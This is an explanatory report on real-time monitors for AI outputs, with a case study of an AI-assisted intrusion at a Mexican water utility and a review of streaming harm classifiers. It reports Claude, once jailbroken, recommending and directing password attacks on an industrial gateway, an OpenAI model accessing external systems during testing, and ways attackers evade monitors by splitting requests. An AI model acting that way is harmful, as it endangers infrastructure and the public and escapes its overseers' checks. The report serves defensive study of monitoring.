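# Real-time monitoring of AI outputs to stop attacks on infrastructure

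## What a runtime output monitor is and what it is meant to catch

A runtime output monitor is a system that evaluates an AI model's output, either as the model generates it or before it takes effect, and can intervene. Most of these models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They generate text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, so a second program can read the text as it is generated and stop it partway. Some models also work as agents, operating software tools on a user's behalf, and part of their output is commands to other computers. A monitor can hold such a command until it passes a check.

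Companies use these systems against many kinds of harm, from abusive language to help with biological weapons. These harms include tampering with infrastructure, as in the AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

The terminology is unsettled. *PGuard* (2026) and *Kelp* (2025), which score text token by token, are called streaming guardrails, while *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "online monitors". "Dynamic gatekeeping" does not appear to be an established technical term. In legal writing, as on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), "AI-gatekeepers" are outside auditors.

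### How it differs from other safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A monitor works from outside the model, without changing its parameters. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that trained refusals change surface behaviour without removing the underlying ability. Refusals can be undone by further training on harmful material or by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain.

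A prompt filter also works from outside the model, but it checks only the input. It can therefore run early and with little compute, but it may miss a dangerous reply to a bland question or flag an alarming question that would have drawn a harmless reply. An exchange classifier deals with this by assessing the output together with the input that led to it.

Reviewers who read logs afterwards have more time and can compare many conversations, but they are too late to block an answer the user has already read or a command that has already run. Developers tend to combine this retrospective analysis with trained refusals and classifiers that act during the exchange. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, describes the three as layers, none of which is a perfect defence alone.

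### One request and the places to stop it

Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an AI agent with access to a plant's network to find out why a pump keeps stopping and fix it.

A monitor can first act on the prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A check on the prompt can run before the main model starts or alongside it. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the check first when starting the agent is itself risky or expensive, and alongside the model when latency (the delay that a user or a controlled system experiences, including any the monitor adds) matters more.

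As the agent begins to explain what it suspects, the monitor can score the text token by token. This limits how much of a harmful answer gets out, but the monitor has to judge half-finished sentences. If it waits for the finished answer, it can judge the whole text, but the user has to wait too, unless the operator accepts that some of the answer may be on the screen before the monitor has judged it.

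To fix the pump, however, the agent has to propose a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, such as one that logs in to a server and changes a setting. OpenAI advises developers of authorised security agents to check each sensitive call before it runs against a written scope that covers the target, the action, its arguments, the identity behind it and the permitted time window. If the reviewer does not respond, the system should "fail closed", which means it blocks the action. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, so a system with both can still leave the tool calls in between unchecked.

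The last place to check is the link to the equipment. By now the engineer's request has become something like an instruction to run a motor at a certain speed. A check here can test whether that speed is safe for the pump, whoever or whatever sent the instruction.

### What happens after an alarm

A monitor allows an exchange when it finds nothing wrong. In a doubtful case, the mildest response is to allow the exchange but log it for later review. A more cautious operator escalates the case to a person or a stronger monitor. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea within a single classifier, which stops after a short calculation when a case is clear and computes further terms when it is not. Users may have to wait during such checks.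 According to an OpenAI help page, some cybersecurity requests need additional safety checks, and users can retry with a faster but less capable model.

Fallback means handing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When the cyber classifiers on Claude Opus 5 flag a request, Anthropic can send it to the older Opus 4.8 and label the answer accordingly. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, with GPT-5.2 as the substitute. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The drawback is that the substitute's own safeguards must handle any danger in the request.

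A refusal can come before an answer begins or partway through it. The most severe response is to suspend access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes certain levels. The suspension can apply to a single user if a business customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, and otherwise to the entire organisation.

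### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these responses start with a score from a classifier, a model that rates how well a request, output or action fits a prohibited class. In this report, scores run from 0 to 1, and the monitor flags anything that scores above a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum compares three ways to produce the score. Developers can instruct a general language model to act as a classifier, which is simple to set up but slow and expensive at high volume. They can also train a classifier for the purpose, which takes more work but costs less to run. An activation probe costs even less. It is a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each token, instead of its text. Probes usually need retraining for every new version of the main model, and they may perform poorly on unfamiliar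 cases.

Any monitor can flag a permitted exchange or action, which is a false positive, or let a prohibited one through, which is a false negative. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. The table shows the results for 1,000 invented requests, 20 prohibited and 980 permitted, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Prohibited, flagged | Prohibited, let through (false negatives) | Permitted, flagged (false positives) | Permitted, let through | Flag rate |
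|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 975 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 30 | 950 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 120 | 860 | 13.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches five more prohibited requests and disturbs 25 more legitimate users. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only two more and disturbs another 90. The exchange rate gets worse because the remaining prohibited requests look much like ordinary ones. (Real traffic may well contain a far smaller share of prohibited requests than 2 per cent, which makes the false positives weigh more heavily.)

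Schirmer and colleagues offer a method for choosing the threshold. The operator sets a limit on the false-alarm rate, collects examples that people or a trusted model have labelled, and makes the monitor as strict as that limit allows. In the simpler of their two procedures, if the monitor wrongly flags *k* of *n* permitted examples, then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) must not exceed the limit. The added 1 allows for the finite sample. If the invented requests serve as the labelled set, a threshold of 0.5 gives 31/981, or about 3.2 per cent, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 121/981, or about 12.3 per cent. An operator with a limit of 5 per cent would therefore choose 0.5 from the three thresholds. A parallel procedure limits missed detections. Both guarantees depend on future traffic resembling the labelled examples, and an attacker has good reason to send traffic that does not.

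A well-chosen threshold also cannot make up for a classifier that scores text poorly. When the same researchers tested their method on harmful conversations, a classifier trained to judge partial text caught nearly all of the harmful cases in one data set. The share caught by Llama Guard, a more general safety classifier, stayed below 80 per cent on another. The data sets differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that performance depends heavily on how well a classifier suits its task.

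Anthropic has used both ways of adjusting a monitor. For Fable 5, it widened the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block to miss fewer harmful ones. This corresponds to moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the other way. Anthropic revised the written rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it on new data, and reported that it flagged many fewer benign requests while still generally catching harmful and dual-use ones. A better classifier can reduce one kind of error while adding less of the other than moving the threshold would.

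### What counts as manipulating infrastructure

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment in infrastructure, such as pumps and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, includes industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems under the term. A typical plant has programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers that open valves and start motors. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system above them gathers readings from many sites and lets operators send instructions from a control room. An intruder who reaches the OT can change what the machinery does.

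The other kind of infrastructure is shared computing infrastructure, which includes production servers that run live services and code repositories where organisations keep the software that they and others install. Damage can spread, since thousands of machines may install software from one altered repository. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates requests involving both kinds of infrastructure by the harm they could do. It rates searching a company's cloud storage for passwords and then deleting the activity logs as a medium risk. Its example in the highest class is a set of changes to a hospital's backup power. Two of the three instructions could pass for ordinary maintenance, and the third would delay the switch to emergency power under certain conditions.

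### Misuse by people, overreach by agents

When a person uses a model to attack someone else's system, the monitor faces an adversary who chooses the wording, can try again after a refusal and can open another account. Evidence of the attack may appear in the request, the answer or the account's history. Suspending the account is at least a partial remedy.

An agent can also exceed its authority without a malicious user. The engineer with the faulty pump only wants the pump to work, but the agent might switch off an alarm that stands in its way or log in to a system that nobody told it to touch. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*,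 guidance from the US cyber agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists bypassing safety processes among the risks of putting AI into OT.

A prompt filter is close to useless against overreach, because the prompt is harmless. The monitor has to compare what the agent is about to do with what someone authorised it to do, which requires a written record of that authorisation.

### Why the target is hard to define

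Most security techniques are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A water company that wants to know whether outsiders could take over its pumps has to hire people to try. Anthropic prohibits outright using Fable 5 to sabotage physical processes such as power and water supply, but it places security assessments of industrial control systems in a separate class of high-risk work that professionals do every day. For now it blocks that class as well, though it concedes that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation.

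A single request seldom reveals the user's intent, and users can lie about it. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other. They conclude that a policy should set aside stated intent and judge the technical content by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much skill the answer supplies, how far it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

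Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, also hold that an agent cannot reliably verify a claim of authorisation, but they want it to examine the target before deciding, and always to refuse offensive testing of government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. (They call this list a starting point, and it does not include water supply.) In their test on realistic websites from those four fields, agents first examined their surroundings and then refused, as the framework requires, in only 18 of 800 runs. The eight models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that refusal training alone had not given the tested models this kind of judgement.

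The two proposals seem compatible, but each leaves a gap. Technical content looks the same in an authorised test and a criminal intrusion, while a fixed list of forbidden targets also blocks the people who protect them. Both proposals are also vulnerable to an attacker who splits the work into small, unremarkable requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own framework and consider judging requests one at a time necessary but not sufficient.

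## An AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into the office computer network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, a large city in northern Mexico. The attacker used AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. While mapping the network, Claude identified a server that linked the network to the utility's operational technology, then tried a long list of passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data.

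The utility was one target in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The main account of the intrusion is *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that uncovered the campaign, had asked Dragos to examine the threat to the utility's equipment.

### What the investigators had to go on

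Gambit found the campaign while looking for publicly visible traces of recent attacks. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), one of the traces it found contained extensive conversations between the attacker and Claude. Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts from the intrusions, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

Material of this kind is good evidence of what the attacker wanted and what the models produced, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks. The victims added little information when the story broke. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and the tax authority, as SC Media reports, also dismissed the claim. The utility did not immediately comment. The number of victims is also unsettled. Gambit counts nine government bodies, according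 to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 organisations plus the utility.

Both firms also have a commercial interest in the findings. Gambit published its findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding, and Dragos sells a monitoring platform for industrial networks. The central claim still looks well supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI each banned accounts that the attacker had used. The evidence about the utility's industrial systems comes mainly from Dragos.

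### How the attacker divided the work

Dragos called Claude the "primary technical executor". Claude planned the intrusion with the attacker, wrote the tools, and revised them based on what worked. The attacker used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only processed the data that came back and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

The largest program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and the attacker used it after getting into a network. Its techniques were all publicly known, and Dragos found nothing in it specific to industrial equipment. The speed of development impressed the analysts. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days, and Dragos estimates that the models reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours. However, Gambit found that the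 attacker had broken into several of the organisations by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In its first account, in February, Gambit described a larger role for OpenAI's models. Claims Journal reports that when Claude ran into trouble, the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move from one computer to another, which credentials a system required and how likely the victims were to notice. OpenAI's statements, discussed below, do not support this version.

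In either version, neither company could see the whole operation. Anthropic's systems handled the intrusion, while OpenAI's received stolen records with perhaps little sign of how the user had obtained them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002, in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. That campaign had already shown that an attacker can divide harmful work into requests that each look ordinary.

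### What a monitor could have seen

Neither developer has published what its monitors recorded during the campaign, but it is still possible to look for signals in the text and commands from each stage.

In the opening requests, the attacker asked Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker and find weaknesses in government networks. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. A monitor could have seen the topic, the names of public bodies and the unverified claim of authorisation. These are weak evidence of an attack, since people who take part in bug bounties make similar requests.

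When the attacker then added rules about deleting logs and command history, Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," according to a transcript that Gambit gave to reporters. An honest tester has to document the work for the client, so the request contradicted the claimed purpose. A monitor can detect this kind of contradiction without knowing who the user is, which makes it a much better signal than the topic or the target.

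That exchange concerned the federal tax authority, and the attacker got past the objection by changing approach. A monitor that scored each exchange separately would have lost the warning sign at that point, because the later requests no longer contained the suspicious rules. A system can connect the refusal, the renewed attempts and the eventual success only if it keeps a record of the account, as detection across many requests does.

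A monitor may have had no AI output to check during the break-in at the utility, because the attacker entered some networks by hand and the utility's may have been one of them. Dragos dates the break-in to January but does not describe how the attacker got in.

Next the attacker had Claude survey the internal network, using much the same commands an administrator would run to take an inventory. The results probably included the utility's name. A monitor could have used the name to identify the network as a water supplier's, but not to determine whether the user worked there.

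The tools Claude wrote were clearer signs of an attack. They collected credentials, raised the attacker's level of access and automated movement from one computer to the next. Linder and colleagues' framework would presumably rate such a program high. But Claude built it up over many rounds of revision, and a request to repair a function that has just failed is about the most common request a coding agent gets. To detect more than routine debugging, a monitor would have had to assess the whole program, or at least keep a record of its purpose. Claude was also revising the tools in response to results from live networks, which made an exercise or a classroom example unlikely, but the same pattern would have appeared in an authorised penetration test (a staged attack that an organisation commissions to find its own weaknesses).

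### The target that the attacker had not asked for

During the survey, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between control equipment and office systems. The server also hosted a platform for monitoring and controlling the equipment, with a login page that anyone on the internal network could open. Dragos reports that the attacker had shown no prior interest in operational technology and no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude still recognised what the server was within hours of gaining access to the network, and rated it a strategically significant target.

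SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude then recommended the server as a priority, noted that a single password protected it, and proposed guessing the password as the most promising way in. Claude consulted the vendor's documentation, assembled lists of likely passwords and directed two automated rounds of attempts. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or saw any of the industrial network behind the login page.

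For runtime monitoring this is the most important finding in the case. A filter on the attacker's prompts would have had nothing to flag at this point, because the prompts asked for a general survey. The idea of going after the water system first appeared in Claude's own text. A monitor of outputs could have seen an industrial control system, an assessment of its value to an intruder and a proposal for getting in, all within a short stretch of output. (A check that also covers the results of an agent's commands might have seen the server's name somewhat earlier. In a long list of machines, a name says little.)

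The finding applies to the discovery of the server, but perhaps not to the attempted attack on it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Claude produced the password attack after the attacker told it to attack the gateway. Dragos' blog post mentions no such instruction, and SecurityWeek reports that the model recommended the step. If the attacker did give that instruction, a prompt filter could have caught it, but only after the attacker had already seen the dangerous assessment.

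It is less clear that a monitor should have stopped Claude at the assessment. A security consultant hired by the utility would also have called the gateway a critical asset and pointed out the single password. The next step, automated login attempts against one machine, looks like a better place to intervene, because the output was then a command that a monitor could have held for approval. Authorised testers guess passwords too, but waiting for approval would hinder them much less than losing the assessment altogether.

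Deciding who should give the approval is harder. A written scope, which OpenAI recommends for security agents, works when an honest operator wants to limit what an agent does. In Monterrey the operator was the intruder and could have written any scope. The document would have helped only if the developer had confirmed it with the utility.

After the failed attempts, the attacker focused on stealing data. SOCRadar, citing Gambit's figures, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bids from the utility. Data stolen elsewhere in the campaign was far more sensitive and included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. A monitor at OpenAI could have seen large volumes of government records being submitted for summary. That is a weak signal, since auditors and breach investigators submit the same kind of material.

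### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

An Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, according to Claims Journal. The representative said the attacker kept trying to jailbreak Claude until an attempt worked, and that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. Anthropic feeds examples of such misuse back into Claude. The representative also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's latest models, included "probes" that can disrupt misuse. These were presumably activation probes.

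Anthropic's statement leaves out most of what one would need to judge the safeguards. Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the attacker had used, whether any probe or classifier for cyber misuse was running on it in January, or whether its own systems had flagged the accounts before Gambit contacted it. The order of events in the statement suggests that Gambit's tip came first, but that is a guess. By Gambit's account, Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. Whatever safeguards were running did not prevent that, and the bans came too late to protect the stolen data.

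OpenAI's two statements differ in emphasis. In February it said that it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that violated its policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. In May it told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, that the attacker had used other companies' models to carry out the campaign, but had used GPT-4.1 in parallel to analyse and summarise content from the compromised systems. It called such analysis "inherently dual use".

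Both statements can be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but still wrote the summaries. Someone who read only the first statement would have concluded that OpenAI's models contributed nothing. The second describes a kind of false negative that is hard to avoid, because the text of a stolen record seldom shows that it was stolen.

In the Monterrey case, Claude's trained refusals slowed the attacker without stopping the campaign, and its output contained signals a monitor could have used. The case is not a test of output monitoring, because only Anthropic can say whether a monitor missed those signals, flagged them without effect, or was not running.

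### How close the attacker came

The attacker in Monterrey had no specialised knowledge of operational technology or industrial control systems and did not get past a login page. Claude supplied enough expertise to recognise an important server, which is far less than operating a water system requires. Some reactions went well beyond this evidence. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge".

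Organizations closer to the sector were more restrained. Dragos writes that current models do not give attackers new capabilities against industrial systems, and that it has not seen autonomous AI compromise such systems in real attacks. In its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, calls AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but warns that they make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

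Help Net Security calls the attack on the gateway worthless and attributes its failure to decent password practice. It compares the case with two others from a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors by changing the positions of a few valves. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a logic error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to alter the plant's settings. On this reading, attacks on machinery have stayed rare because few attackers know enough about the machinery, not because it is difficult to send a command to a controller.

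The argument is persuasive about the past and also explains why the article still presents Monterrey as worrying. Claude supplied some of the scarce knowledge, namely that this server mattered and why. Dragos similarly observes that many more attackers work on office networks than on industrial ones, and that AI models can now direct the larger group towards equipment it would have overlooked.

Dragos concludes that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and need to watch their industrial networks for intruders. That may well be right, but this intrusion is an odd example, because prevention worked at the boundary that mattered most. It worked by a thin margin, since only one password protected the management platform and Claude's guesses included the vendor's default passwords. If one of them had worked, the attacker would have needed to know what to do with the utility's equipment,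 and nothing in the case indicates whether Claude would have explained it or refused. Any protection would then have depended on Claude's response and on whatever checks the utility had at the equipment itself.

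## Judging an answer before it is finished: the Streaming Content Monitor

A monitor that judges only finished answers would have had to hold back every user's text until each answer was complete to catch Claude's suggestion in Monterrey before the attacker read it. An obvious remedy is to run the same classifier repeatedly on the unfinished text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this partial detection, and they call judging the complete answer full detection. They found that ordinary classifiers do partial detection badly and built one for the purpose, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM).

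An ordinary classifier is trained only on complete answers, so it judges every fragment as if it were complete. Li and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind from several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless answers when given the full text. When it worked through the same answers token by token, it flagged 37 per cent, even though an answer counted as harmful only after ten alarms at a high threshold. It missed fewer than 2 per cent of the harmful answers.

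### Labelling harm word by word

To learn from fragments, a classifier needs examples that mark where in an answer the harm is, but most collections of harmful answers have only one label per answer. Li and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for individual words.

The researchers started with responses from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and generated more harmful ones with a version of Llama 3.1 that lacks safety training. Three automated moderation services voted on whether each new response was harmful. A language model then split the responses into sentences and labelled each one, and the researchers kept only responses whose sentence labels agreed with the overall label. Finally, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions.

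The last step is crude, since in a sentence about breaking into a server, "server" gets the same label as "breaking". The researchers had first tried two subtler methods. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the words to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other had GPT-4o-mini make the text harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found that neither method gave reasonable labels.

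The filtering step probably made the dataset easier than real traffic by removing the harmless answers that a monitor is most likely to misjudge. The researchers began with 29,564 harmless responses and kept 16,245. They presumably dropped answers in which the language model had found a harmful-looking sentence, such as safety lectures that describe the danger they warn against.

FineHarm also has few cases like Monterrey's, where a general request led to a dangerous suggestion. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, only 160 followed a harmless prompt. The SCM is an exchange classifier, meaning it reads the prompt along with the answer, so it can often predict harm before the answer starts. It cannot rely on the prompt alone, because FineHarm has about 6,000 harmless responses to harmful prompts. But with a tenth of the data set aside for testing, the test set probably has about 16 harmful responses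 to harmless prompts.

### Training and the stopping rule

The SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with two scorers in place of its usual output layer. One scores each token, based on the prompt and everything generated so far. The other judges the response as a whole from the model's internal state at the last token. Training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss, which has three parts:

*L* = *α* · *L*(token) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(response) + *β* · *L*(logic)

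The first part penalises wrong scores for tokens and the second penalises wrong scores for responses, with *α* setting the balance. The third, weighted by *β*, penalises a contradiction, since a harmful response should contain at least one harmful token. If *h* is the score for the whole response and *m* is the highest score of any token in it, then

*L*(logic) = −log(1 − *h* + *h* · *m*)

If the response scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the bracket comes to 0.28 and the penalty to 1.27. If one token scores 0.95 instead, the penalty falls to 0.05. A response score of 0.1 with a token at 0.9 is also a contradiction, but the penalty is only 0.01, so this part of the loss mainly discourages missed harm.

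Both scorers share an underlying network, so training on complete answers also shapes the token scores. Li and colleagues describe a response that warns that poaching is illegal and damages communities, then continues with "However" and gives step-by-step instructions. They report that the monitor had learned to attend to words that signal this kind of shift.

After training, the researchers discard the scorer for whole responses. In use, the monitor counts the tokens that score at or above a threshold and stops the answer at the *k*th such token. The 7-billion-parameter version uses a threshold of 0.7 and a *k* of 4. As the researchers raised *k*, precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low *k* for a children's service and a higher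 one for customer support.

The flagged tokens need not be next to each other, and the count never resets, which could cause false positives in long outputs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, at random, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting four flags. For an agent's output of 5,000 tokens, the chance would be about 73 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but an operator who applies a *k* chosen on short answers to long ones should expect more false positives.

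### How accurate it is, and on what

The researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, complete answers | Ordinary classifier, fragments | SCM, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
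| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

In the two smaller sizes, training the model to judge fragments recovers almost everything the ordinary classifier loses. In the largest size, the SCM even beats full detection, but that result is somewhat suspect. The beginning of an answer cannot contain more information than the whole, and the 7-billion-parameter full detector also did worse than the smaller ones, so its training may have gone poorly.

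On average, the SCM needed only the first 18 per cent of a response's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first tenth of their length and over 80 per cent within the first 30 per cent.

Without the logic part of the loss, macro F1 fell to 94.8, 92.5 and 96.1 for the three monitor sizes, and the largest monitor missed nearly 8 per cent of harmful responses instead of 3 per cent. Training on response labels alone led to frequent false alarms. The best results came with *α* between about 0.2 and 0.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.9 with the grammatical word labels, 92.8 with labels from the deletion method and 89.9 with labels from the comparison of two models.

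These figures all come from FineHarm's test set, and the monitor did much worse elsewhere. *PGuard* includes a retest of the largest SCM on eight datasets. Its F1 for harmful responses was 0.973 on FineHarm, close to the original result, but 0.782 on average and only 0.590 on XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. The SCM also flagged 9.1 per cent of replies from WildChat, a set of real conversations that the retest treated as harmless, while the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, another open monitor, flagged 1.9 per cent. PGuard's developers had a rival system to promote, and some of the WildChat flags may have been justified. Still, the near-match on FineHarm suggests that they ran the SCM correctly, and the pattern is consistent with training data that had lost its awkward harmless cases.

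### How long the user waits

Li and colleagues measure how much of an answer their monitor reads, but not how many seconds it takes. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to write an answer of 1,000 tokens, at 50 tokens a second. If a monitor checks only the complete answer, the user sees nothing for those 20 seconds plus the time for the check.

Suppose the monitor checks text in batches of 50 tokens and takes 0.1 seconds per batch. The first batch takes 1 second to write and 0.1 seconds to check, so the user first sees text after 1.1 seconds. The table shows some variations.

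| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete | Unchecked text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 20 s plus the check | 20 s plus the check | None |
| Batches of 50, model pauses for each check | 1.1 s | 22 s | None |
| Batches of 50, checks run in parallel | 1.1 s | 20.1 s | None |
| Batches of 10, model pauses for each check | 0.3 s | 30 s | None |
| Batches of 10, checks run in parallel | 0.3 s | 20.1 s | None |
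| Batches of 50, text shown at once | 0.02 s | 20 s | Up to 55 tokens |

Smaller batches deliver the first words sooner but require more checks, which is slow if the model has to stop for each one. Parallel checking removes most of that delay, because the model writes the next batch while the monitor checks the previous one. But the model writes five tokens in 0.1 seconds, so with batches of fewer than five tokens, a monitor that handles one batch at a time falls further behind with each batch. Checking every token separately would take it 100 seconds. Token-by-token monitoring therefore needs a check that takes a few milliseconds at most.

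If the operator shows text before checking it, the delay disappears, but by the time the monitor has judged a batch of 50 tokens, the user has seen all 50 and the five that followed. This may be a poor choice for a chat, because people read far more slowly than 50 tokens a second. If the operator checked the text first, readers would hardly notice the checks after an initial wait of about a second.

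The example also assumes that each check takes the same time, which is true only if the monitor keeps its earlier calculations. A monitor that started again from the first word each time would process 10,500 tokens over the 20 batches instead of 1,000. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches. When the team's full-answer classifier reread all the text so far after every 32 tokens, its running time rose steeply with the length of the answer. The streaming version does not reread, and its running time grew almost in proportion to length.

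### What an early verdict can cost

A fast monitor still has to decide before it knows how the text will end, and some harmless answers look harmful at first. Suppose a water company's engineer asks how to protect a pumping station. A good answer might first explain how an intruder would get from the office network to the controllers, and then how to block each step. A monitor that stops the answer after the first paragraph would leave the engineer with a description of the attack but no way to prevent it. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two weaknesses of streaming monitors to this missing context: they block sensitive but harmless text too often, and they are less robust to jailbreaks.

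The other drawback is that nobody can take back text the user has already read. Holding each batch until the monitor approves it helps only if the monitor detects the harm in that batch. The SCM's average of 18 per cent would be 180 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, or a fairly long paragraph. Much of that may be harmless preamble, but in a technical answer it could contain the one detail the user needed.

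An agent's output can have consequences beyond what someone reads. Stopping an agent in mid-sentence does not restore the server logs it has deleted or restart a pump it has switched off, and the stop may itself do damage if the agent has closed one valve but not yet opened another. However, nobody is waiting to read a command as it is written. At 50 tokens a second, a 60-token command takes 1.2 seconds to write, so a system loses little by holding the tool call until it is complete and then checking it as a whole.

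### Later streaming monitors

Several groups have since tried to make early verdicts more reliable. The Qwen team changed how it labels tokens. At each point in a harmful answer, the team had several models continue the text and checked whether at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then classified the text so far as safe or unsafe, without guessing at what came next. The first token to pass both tests marks the start of the harm. This avoids the SCM's assumption that every noun in a harmful sentence is harmful.

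Qwen3Guard's streaming version also has a different stopping rule. It flags an answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so scattered errors do not add up over a long text. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version scores about two points lower than the full-answer version. In 813 answers where people had marked the first harmful sentence, its first flag fell within that sentence about 86 per cent of the time. It was slower when the output included the model's informal reasoning before the answer, detecting harm within 128 tokens in about 67 per cent of cases. This matters for agents because they often produce a lot of such reasoning.

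*Kelp* raises a different objection to FineHarm, which is that FineHarm's responses come from a mixture of other models, while a deployed monitor has to judge the particular model it protects. The researchers had ten open models answer the same kinds of prompts and labelled 268,000 of the resulting prompt-response pairs. A monitor for a Qwen model worked nearly as well when trained on responses from a larger Qwen model, but noticeably worse when trained on responses from a Llama model. The objection seems sound, though it means an operator may have to collect new data whenever it changes models.

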